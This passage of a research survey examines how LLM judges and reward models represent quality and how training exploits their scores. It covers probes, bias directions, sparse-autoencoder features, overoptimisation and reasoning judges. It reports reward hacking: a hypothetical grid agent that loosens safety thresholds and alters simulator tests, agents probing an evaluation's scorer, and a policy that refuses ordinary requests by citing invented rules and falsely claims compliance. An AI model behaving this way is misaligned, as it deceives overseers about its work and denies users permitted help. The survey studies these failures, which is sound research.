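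The copied activations contain everything the judge has computed by that layer, including which answer came first and which is longer, so a flipped verdict doesn't show that the signal the probe found caused the flip. The depth at which a verdict first flipped also didn't predict how much a judge gained from its probe (correlation 0.06).

Mukherjee and Sitaram acknowledge that the third claim remains open. There is some reason to doubt it on adversarial LLMBar. If a judge's activations favour the right answer but its verdict is wrong, either the judge did not use that information or something else outweighed it.

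Decodability is also limited as evidence of what the judge values, because the probe was trained on human labels. If we reversed every label and retrained the probe, it would pick the worse answer 84.6% of the time, but this wouldn't show that the judge valued bad answers. The activations describe the two texts in detail, and the probe learns from the labels which differences count in an answer's favour. Its success shows that the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones in some way, but not that the judge holds the value the probe reads out.

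Two facts limit this objection. The probe has only 49 adjustable numbers and can do very little computation of its own, so the judge must already have computed something close to the relevant distinction. Girrbach and colleagues also trained a second set of probes without any preference labels, using only labels for whether a strong or a weak language model had written each answer. On Qwen3 14B, these probes matched the ones trained on preferences, at 0.78. The judge's activations evidently make some broad difference in quality or style easy to find with either kind of label.

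### Directions that carry bias

So far, interventions have shown more about where judges' errors arise than about where their good judgments do. Mukherjee and Sitaram traced part of the bias towards one position to a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Switching off the heads they ranked highest reduced the bias by 33–54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%.

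Length bias corresponded to a *direction* in the activations, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across their entries. Removing that direction changed the measured bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight bias the other way. But the judges agreed with human labels no more often than before, so removing the length bias was not enough to bring the useful information the probe had found into their verdicts.

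The most detailed work on such directions is *Inside the Unfair Judge* by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026). They took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and added cues that should not affect the score, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, or an attribution to GPT-2 or to an extremist. In four of the seven types of bias, the text of the answer stayed exactly the same.

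Negative cues lowered the average score from each of the seven judges, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3 14B on a scale of 1 to 10. The note about unhappy reviewers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 1.56 points on average. Positive cues had a much smaller effect, and a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful even lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores.

Each type of bias moved the activations inside three open-weight judges along its own set of directions, about three to five per type at a late layer. Xu and colleagues tested the main direction for three of the negative biases. Adding it to the activations for a clean answer produced the biased score without changing the text. Subtracting it from the activations for a biased answer brought the score back to near normal. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different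 bias had about half the effect of the matching one, so the biases overlap but are not interchangeable.

The same directions also helped predict mistakes. A simple classifier used them to identify answers whose scores would drop by at least a point. On three benchmarks it wasn't trained on, the classifier ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen fair score 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that saw only the text.

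Xu and colleagues show that these directions are sufficient to move the score, but they don't claim that a judge's biased scores normally arise through them. It is also debatable whether every such effect is an error. A judge that cannot tell whether a medical answer is correct might reasonably give some weight to what reviewers thought of it. Giving weight to the author's social identity is more clearly an error, and on BBQ, a benchmark about social bias, the negative identity cue lowered answers' scores by two points.

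A judge's internal representation can be rich without representing good values. Its activations can separate seven kinds of irrelevant cue, and that structure is as detailed as anything the probes have found about quality.

### Named features in reward models

A *sparse autoencoder* works without labels, so unlike a probe, it can find properties that researchers didn't label in advance. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few *features* out of many thousands. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to by reading the text that activates it.

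Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put one inside a reward model. They trained the autoencoder on general web text at the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, discarded the later layers and attached the reward head directly to the features:

score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

Here zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its weight. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, M is 65,536, and at most 192 features are active for any answer. A feature that responds to passages of calculation and programming has a positive weight, and one that responds to advice on theft, hacking and self-harm has a negative weight. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a safety-related feature by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts but barely changed for other answers.

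This reward model's score is the weighted sum of its features, so every active feature with a nonzero weight contributes to it. But the features may not mean what their descriptions suggest. GPT-4o wrote each description after reading a sample of text for that feature. The feature labelled "ethical considerations" is active on a warning about sending sensitive information by email, but also on a stock closing line inviting further questions. A developer who raised its weight to encourage ethical answers might get more closing lines of this kind.

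Making the features explicit did not reduce accuracy. The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model built on Llama 8B. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. The distinctions the autoencoder had learned from ordinary web text therefore helped predict people's preferences.

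Conventional reward models seem to lose information between their middle layers and the score. For the nine in Mukherjee and Sitaram's collection, rewards read from the best middle layer correlated with human labels at 0.355, compared with 0.055 for the final score.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, compare more directly what a reward model's score and its features reveal. They trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons chosen mainly for safety, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations. For each feature, they compared total activation on preferred and rejected answers. They had GPT-4o rate the features with the largest contrasts for relevance to safety, and kept 32.

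They used these features to rank the training comparisons by how strongly each one taught safety. To test the ranking, they reversed the labels on the top 5% and trained a new reward model from scratch on the altered data. For comparison, they also reversed the labels on a random 5%, and on 5% selected using the gap between the reward model's two scores. The results below are for the smaller of their two models.

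| How the reversed comparisons were selected | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 92.30 | 89.39 |
| At random | 92.84 | 84.08 |
| By the gap between scores | 77.70 | 57.54 |
| By the safety features | 71.76 | 91.34 |

Selecting comparisons by features damaged safety but left chat intact, whereas selecting by score damaged performance in every area, because a large score gap shows how strongly the model favours one answer but not why. Selecting by features could also improve safety, though the effect was smaller. Removing the 4% of comparisons that ranked lowest raised safety accuracy to 94.20, against 92.97 when the same share was removed at random.

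The experiment shows that the features carry information about safety that the score alone does not. It doesn't show how much the original reward model relied on those 32 features, because the measured changes are in new models trained on different data. The feature names may also be misleading. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harm, yet the feature is more active on the preferred answers. This may be because good refusals often mention the harm they decline to help with.

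### Every one-word answer

A large enough set of scores can also reveal a reward model's values without access to its activations. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open-source reward models to score every possible one-token reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 replies for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

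Two reward models from the same developer gave words noticeably different rankings. The one built on Gemma put "LOVE" at the top, followed by words such as "felicity" and "wonder". The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. Among all ten reward models, those built on the same language model tended to give similar rankings, even after Christian and colleagues accounted for the reward models' positions on a public leaderboard. So part of what a reward model favours seems to come from the language model it was built on, not from the annotators.

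The bottom of the rankings is more troubling. The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" −11.3, the second-lowest score of any token and below the −11.1 it gave "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suggest that names for minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected, harmful training examples, so the reward model learns to penalize the names themselves. This resembles the biases found by Xu and colleagues, except that it is visible in the scores, though someone who looked at the scores for only a few ordinary answers would probably miss it.

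Reward models are trained to compare full answers, so one-word replies are an unusual test, and a word's score alone may not predict its effect within a paragraph. But the rankings show that reward models with similar benchmark results can encode different priorities, including some that nobody chose.

### Putting the information into training labels

If a judge's activations contain useful information that its verdicts omit, a developer could use a probe on those activations to label training data. Mukherjee and Sitaram tried this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They labelled the same pairs in three ways, using a judge's verdicts, a probe on that judge and the original human labels. They trained a small policy on each version and tested its accuracy on held-out human-labelled pairs.

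| Pairs and policy size | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| LLMBar, 3 billion parameters | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 |

On LLMBar, the probe's labels recovered most of what the verdicts had lost, at least for the smaller policy. The gain on RewardBench 2 was small. Across five such comparisons, the probe's labels did better in four and roughly the same in the fifth.

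These results have the same weakness as the headline figure of 0.846. The labels came from an ordinary probe without the surface controls, and on LLMBar a policy could do well by learning to favour short answers. The LLMBar test set also had only 80 pairs. The accuracy figures measure how well the policy chooses between existing answers, so they don't show whether it would write better ones.

Human labels can be used to train a probe or to fine-tune the judge itself. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the two on four judges, using 256 labels per benchmark and fine-tuning only a small set of weights added to each judge. Average accuracy across three benchmarks was 0.550 for the original verdicts, 0.634 for the probes and 0.724 for the fine-tuned judges. But when they retrained every weight of a 24-billion-parameter judge with default settings, its accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.659, while a probe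 trained on the same labels reached 0.753. They don't claim that probes beat well-tuned retraining.

In each of these cases, people had to supply labels before the extra information could affect a verdict or a policy. Without these labels, the policy trained on the judge's verdicts for LLMBar ended up at 0.463, regardless of how much information the judge's activations contained.

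## Why can training exploit the score whatever the judge represents?

When a policy is trained on a judge's verdicts, information in the judge's activations reaches the policy only if it affects those verdicts. The same is true of reinforcement learning on any scalar score, and the rule for updating the policy shows why.

### Where the judge enters the update

After the policy writes an answer y to a prompt x, a typical algorithm changes the policy's weights in proportion to

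(score(x, y) − baseline) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability the policy assigns to the answer, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. The baseline is a comparison value, such as the average score of the group. Practical algorithms add refinements, such as a limit on the size of each step, but the judge still contributes only the score. Adding a KL penalty doesn't change this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), for example, uses an objective whose penalty compares the policy with its starting version and doesn't involve the judge.

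Suppose a developer replaced the judge with a table listing the score the judge would give each possible answer. With the same random samples, training would produce the same policy, even though the table has no internal representations. The judge's internal representations can therefore affect the policy only by changing the scores.

A hypothetical judge computes three features of a medical answer: its substance s, its confident tone t, and u, which is 1 if the judge detects that a claim lacks support and 0 otherwise. The reward head gives u no weight, so the score is s + 0.5t + 0u. The table compares this judge with one that gives u a weight of −3. The advantages are what GRPO would compute if the policy wrote the table's three answers as a group.

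| Answer (s, t, u) | Score, weight 0 on u | Advantage | Score, weight −3 on u | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 0, 0) | 2 | −0.71 | 2 | 1.34 |
| B (1, 2, 1) | 2 | −0.71 | −1 | −1.07 |
| C (1, 4, 1) | 3 | 1.41 | 0 | −0.27 |

With no weight on u, A and B tie and C wins. A probe could read the lack of support from the judge's activations perfectly, but training would still make answers like C more likely and answers like A less likely. With a weight of −3, the same information affects the score and A wins.

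A trained judge can detect unsupported claims and still ignore them when scoring, because the ability to detect them can come from the language model it was built on, while the comparisons fix the weights. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two answers' scores contains the weight on u multiplied by the difference in u. If both answers in every training pair are equally well supported, that product is always zero and the loss is the same for any weight. The judge would also do well on held-out pairs of the same kind, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem.

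The penalty on u must also be large enough. C beats A unless the weight on u is below −1, and even at −3 a more confident answer D, with features (1, 10, 1), scores 1 + 5 − 3 = 3 and beats A. If tone can rise without limit, a confident enough answer will overcome any fixed penalty. A judge can prevent this by letting the features interact, as in s + 0.5t(1 − u), which gives no credit for confidence when a claim lacks support. B, C and D then score 1 each and A wins with 2. This rule still depends on the judge detecting unsupported claims. If the policy finds an invented citation that keeps u at 0, a version of C with that citation scores 3 again.

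*Better Call Reward* (2026) tested a training score that rewarded surface features of legal answers and had no penalty for failing to commit to a conclusion. The paper proves that never committing is the best policy under any such score. After training, the score rose on 84 held-out questions but correctness did not. The paper describes the policy as having "optimised correctly for the wrong objective". The score was much cruder than a modern judge, so this small experiment shows the effect of a zero weight but not how often rich judges have one.

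*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists misweighting as one of three recognized types of error in a training reward. Getting the weights roughly right doesn't rule out reward hacking. A training reward is "unhackable" if a policy can never raise it while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, apart from trivial cases, a training reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, according to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

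### How selection magnifies error

Even a judge with no systematic fault makes some random errors, and selection favours answers whose errors raise their scores. Suppose that

score = true value + error

where the two parts are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The true value has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* how to split a high score between the two parts. On average, the share that is true value equals its share of the variance, which here is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

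| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

Errors average zero over all answers, but the error in the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers averages 0.7. The top score therefore overstates the answer's quality, and the overstatement grows with the number of answers. The top answer's true quality also keeps rising, so if all judges made errors of this kind, developers could optimize hard against an imperfect score and get answers only somewhat worse than their scores suggest.

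The result changes if very large errors are more common. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed. If both have a variance of 0.25, an error above 1 occurs for about 2% of answers under either distribution. An error above 4 occurs for about one answer in 2,500 under the t-distribution, and for less than one in a quadrillion under the normal distribution.

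The next table gives the average true value of all answers whose scores exceed a threshold.

| Answers scoring above | True value, normal error | True value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 0.3 |

With heavy-tailed error, answers that score above 10 are worse on average than answers that score above 3. A true value near 10 is so unlikely that a score of 10 almost always comes from an ordinary answer with a huge error. A developer who tested the judge on typical answers would see the same error variance whether or not the errors were heavy-tailed.

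### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves an extreme version of it. As in the example above, the paper treats the score as the sum of true value and error. If the error is independent of the true value, has a sufficiently regular heavy tail, and has a much heavier tail than the true value, then as the score threshold rises without limit, the average true value of the answers above it approaches that of unselected answers.

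Their main theorem concerns the KL penalty, which is meant to prevent this outcome by keeping the policy close to its starting point. The theorem assumes that scores under the original policy have a heavy tail and a finite average. It also assumes that adding a token to a text has a predictable result and that the score depends only on the finished text, both of which hold for an ordinary language model. Under these assumptions, for any target average score and any KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within that divergence from the original policy. The theorem doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value.

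Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the original one, but it moves a small probability, c/T, onto answers that score above a very high threshold T. These answers contribute at least (c/T) × T = c to the average score. The KL divergence from the original policy is roughly c/T times the logarithm of how many times more frequent these answers have become. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than T, so the divergence approaches zero as T rises. For the earlier example with heavy-tailed error, the table shows the KL divergence needed to raise the average score by at least 10.

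| Threshold T | Probability moved | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.4 | 12.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.023 | 17.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 22.1 |

In the last row, 99,999 answers in 100,000 come from the original distribution and the remaining one has an extremely high score, so the average true value has barely changed. If the error were normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.023 could raise the average score by at most 0.24. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails, a small divergence allows only a small increase in the average score. They also prove that if true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens towards zero.

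These theorems show that bad policies with high scores and low KL divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and they think training will more likely increase both the score and the divergence. A real judge accepts only texts up to some length, so its scores can't be unlimited, although they can look heavy-tailed over the range that matters.

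One test of whether real judges have heavy tails used two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. The models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, though Starling's distribution on random tokens was ambiguous. The test also included a search for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so there could be extreme scores elsewhere.

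One remedy is to bound the score, because a rubric score between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail. But bounding the score causes trouble if the true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would learn to disregard huge gains and losses if its rewards were clipped.

Another remedy is to replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. At order 2, this is the logarithm of the average of P/Q over the new policy's answers, where P and Q are the answer's probabilities under the new and old policies. Because it averages the ratio before taking the logarithm, a few answers with enormous ratios dominate the result. The divergence in the last column of the table therefore rises as the policy becomes more extreme. They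 prove that limiting this divergence limits how far the score can rise, provided the tail still falls at least as fast as a stretched exponential, exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. In their experiments with heavy-tailed scores and with token sequences built to attack the judge, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the training score closer to the reference score than KL penalties did.

### A reference score that rises and then falls

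Light-tailed scores don't guarantee a good result either. The standard evidence comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who in 2022 used models from the GPT-3 family to measure how a reference score changes as optimization continues. In place of human annotators, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked the large model's score, which they call the gold score.

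They measured distance from the original policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted one curve for each method:

- Best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The gold score starts at zero, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. In both formulas, the α term describes the initial gain and the β term the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Its form was chosen using values of n up to 1,000, then tested successfully at n = 60,000.

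Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same across sizes and β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

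The curve also appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score.

Independent, normally distributed error can't explain a falling gold score, because in the earlier example true value rose with every increase in selection. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model might learn to favour length. Once the policy writes answers longer than any in the data, extra length still raises the score but no longer improves the answers.

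Kwa and colleagues also think that errors in real judges depend on the true value. In their example, selection fails even though every tail is light and the judge is right on average at every level of quality. Suppose true value is normal with variance 1. The judge scores an answer perfectly if its true value is below −1 or above 1, but makes normally distributed errors with variance 4 on the mediocre answers in between. A score above 6 could come from an excellent answer with a true value above 6, which happens about once in a billion answers, or from a mediocre answer with a large error, which happens about once in 800. High scores therefore come almost entirely from mediocre answers, whose true value is at most 1, so the average true value of answers above the threshold stays below 1 however high the threshold is. Kwa and colleagues think dependence probably explains the fall in the gold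 score, but they don't rule out heavy tails in the older reward models.

The gold score comes from a model, so the experiment leaves out any difference between that model's preferences and people's. Gao and colleagues also warned that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for policies that were. A July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the research nonprofit METR.

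### Why accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, whose answers come from the same source as the training data. A high score on this test is compatible with a very bad result from training. Suppose a judge scores every answer correctly except for one in 1,000, which is worthless but gets a higher score than any good answer. It will rank at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly. The probability that best-of-n sampling picks a worthless answer is the probability that the n answers include at least one:

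| n | Probability of picking a worthless answer |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Reinforcement learning can go further than this because each update makes the worthless answers more common. The policy's *regret*, the difference between the best achievable true value and the true value the policy delivers, grows to its maximum even though the judge's average error on the original answers stays tiny.

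Training changes the answers the judge has to score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a survey, says a reward model must stay reliable in the parts of the output space that optimization will "actively seek out". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Early in training, high scores correlate with genuine quality. Later, the policy writes answers unlike the training data, and superficial signs of quality account for most of the score.

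More data of the same kind may not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that reward model parameters fitted to the original policy's answers are statistically inconsistent for the updated policy, so they can stay wrong even with unlimited comparisons. A reward model that can't be accurate everywhere will be most accurate on answers like those it was trained on. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a learned reward by the true reward of the policy it produces rather than by its prediction error on the original data.

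Accuracy is also a poor guide to how quickly a policy will improve. A judge could rank every pair correctly but give all of the current policy's answers nearly the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when scores vary this little, both the training score and the true reward rise slowly under the standard objective. A less accurate judge with more varied scores can therefore improve a policy faster, and the best judge for one policy may not be the best for another. Benchmarks that rank judges by accuracy alone don't measure how quickly a judge will improve a given policy or how reliable its scores are under optimization.

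### Limiting optimization

If scores become unreliable far from the original policy, a developer can keep the trained policy close to it. Common methods are a KL penalty, a fixed limit on KL divergence, early stopping and a small n in best-of-n sampling. In the example with one worthless answer in 1,000, choosing the best of four is quite safe.

Aouad and colleagues provide a formula for how much optimization a set of comparisons can support. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons, K is the limit on KL divergence, and p is the probability that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. The average gain in true reward can't exceed

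σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of K and log(pM) sets the limit. If K is much smaller, the developer gives up improvement that the comparisons could support. If K is larger, the extra freedom can't raise the limit and risks overoptimization. Because the logarithm grows slowly, adding more comparisons soon helps little. With p = 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the data limit by about 8%.

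Tests of the square-root form used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as the judges, with up to 300,000 comparisons. The form fit very well, with R² between 97% and 99%.

The bound applies however the developer turns the comparisons into scores, even with a richer judge, because in this model all information about the true reward comes from the comparisons. But the model also assumes that learning about one answer reveals nothing about another. A judge built on a language model can recognize an unsupported claim in an answer unlike any in the comparisons. If its prior knowledge affects the score, the judge may support more optimization than the formula allows.

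The case for limits is stronger when an agent acts in the world and the score depends on outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the software passes simulation tests. Most power cuts come from protective shutdowns, so a capable agent loosens the safety thresholds to reduce the count and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that acted at random would probably never get a change to the software accepted.

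One paper proves that, under certain conditions, a fixed reward must contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward for a fully capable agent to be safe. The minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as each particular outcome becomes less likely to be attainable, because the reward must then identify more alternatives. The paper estimates that the reward for a real coding agent could need to contain millions or billions of terabytes of information.

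That estimate depends heavily on its inputs. In the simplest version of their model, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical photograph, if one outcome in 100 is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer wants at least a 50% chance of safety. Their much larger figure assumes that specifying a single outcome takes terabytes. The basic theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns why one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that share the same reward, and they argue that the requirement can remain huge if each group is as hard to attain as a single outcome.

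A theorem called "Goldilocks' Law" shows that, with limited optimization, even a reward that contains very little information can produce some improvement over an uninformed policy. It proves that a suitable reward and a suitable level of optimization exist, but doesn't give developers a way to find them.

Early stopping has the same practical difficulty, because finding the point where true value peaks requires a reference score that doesn't share the judge's errors. KL limits also assume that the original policy is acceptable and that a small divergence can't allow a few extreme answers. The second assumption fails with heavy tails. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, so a limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. All these limits sacrifice some of the improvement that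 a better score would have allowed.

### Retraining the judge on new answers

A developer can instead keep the judge up to date. Annotators compare answers from the current policy, the developer retrains the judge on their choices, and training continues with the new judge. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new judge for each round, the final gold score is higher by

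β × d × log k

Going from one round to four adds 1.39βd, and going from four to eight adds half as much. This prediction assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the total distance is the sum of the distances in each round. Retraining also doesn't change the α term, so it doesn't remove the ordinary random error that selection magnifies.

Wolf and colleagues tested the method over four rounds with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the judges had 70 and 160 million. In each round, a reference model with 7 billion parameters labelled the policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. With a single round, the reference score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and eventually fell below zero. Retraining the judge on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original weights each time worked best. The gap between training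 and reference scores narrowed, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds and some overoptimization remained after four.

Restarting the policy mattered because a policy trained continuously across rounds failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with a better judge. By then its answers had become less varied, which leaves later rounds with less to select from. Restarting also has a drawback, since each round has to begin again from the original policy.

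A variant in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* reuses the old comparisons instead of collecting new ones. After one or more policy updates, the developer retrains the judge, giving more weight to old answers that the current policy is likely to write. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. The method requires knowing how likely the original policy was to write each answer. It can also only reweight answers already in the data, so it provides no comparisons for new kinds of answers that the current policy writes.

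New comparisons solve that problem only if the annotators notice what is wrong. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the reference model supplied the labels, so they always matched the reference score, but human annotators can be misled. Suppose they compare the well-supported answer A with the confident but unsupported answer C. If they check the claims and choose A, retraining lowers the weight on u, and the judge's existing ability to detect unsupported claims begins to affect the score. If C's confidence persuades them, retraining can raise the weight on tone, and the new judge will reward the same fault more strongly than the old one.

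## Does a judge that reasons before scoring resist exploitation?

A judge may reward a confident but unsupported answer because it never checked the claims. A *reasoning judge*, a language model that writes out an analysis before it gives a grade, has a chance to check them. This is the clearest case of rich computation reduced to one number, which is all that the policy receives.

Earlier work had shown that reasoning judges do better on judging benchmarks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether these judges also provide better rewards for training.

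### A reference judge and its imitators

The design follows the gold-score experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which graded answers one at a time from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because its reasoning is visible, so other judges can learn from it. They used about 164,000 of its gradings to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters as judges.

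The non-reasoning judges learned to output the reference judge's grade directly. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce its written reasoning as well as its grade, a method called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (judge's grade − reference grade)² / 81

An exact match earned a reward of 1, a grade one point off earned 0.99, the largest possible error earned 0, and unusable output earned −1. This second stage mainly stopped the judges from rambling and repeating themselves, which reduced malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%. Because reasoning takes a lot of compute, the largest reasoning judge had only 8 billion parameters.

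Liu and colleagues then used GRPO to train three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps, with one of the small judges supplying the reward. Gpt-oss-120b provided the reference score by grading the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. A full run took about 120 hours, and runs with a reasoning judge used half of the 64 GPUs just for the judge.

In preliminary runs, policies tended to write answers designed to manipulate the judge, so the final grading instructions told judges to look for such answers and treat them as very poor.

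### Without reasoning, the reference score falls

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually received the top grade of 9 from their training judge. Their reference scores rose at first and then fell, and all of them ended in severe reward hacking. Larger judges generally allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

A KL penalty did not prevent the exploitation either. Liu and colleagues trained the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter judge with four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1, and the reference score declined similarly at each weight.

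A smaller study, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), found a related pattern on school maths problems, where a program can check the answers. Its judges saw a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and gave a verdict without reasoning. The table shows results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and three Qwen2.5 judges. Before training, this policy solved 33% of held-out problems.

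| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points. In one solution that the largest judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A non-reasoning judge must give its verdict without written working, whereas a judge that wrote out the sum would have had a good chance of noticing the error. This is one reason to expect reasoning to help.

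### With reasoning, it keeps rising

When Liu and colleagues used the distilled reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training score again climbed almost to its maximum, but this time the reference score rose too, slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps and then much faster. This would usually be read as a success, because the two scores agree and neither falls. Reasoning helped the 1.7-billion-parameter judge less. Policies trained with it reached a higher peak reference score than those trained with a judge that didn't reason, but their scores still declined afterwards.

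Liu and colleagues then read 100 answers from the strongest policy, which was trained from Llama-3.1-8B against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy had learned to consistently refuse ordinary requests by citing invented rules and to pad its refusals with false claims of compliance. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times, even adding warnings about this strategy, but the model still failed to detect it.

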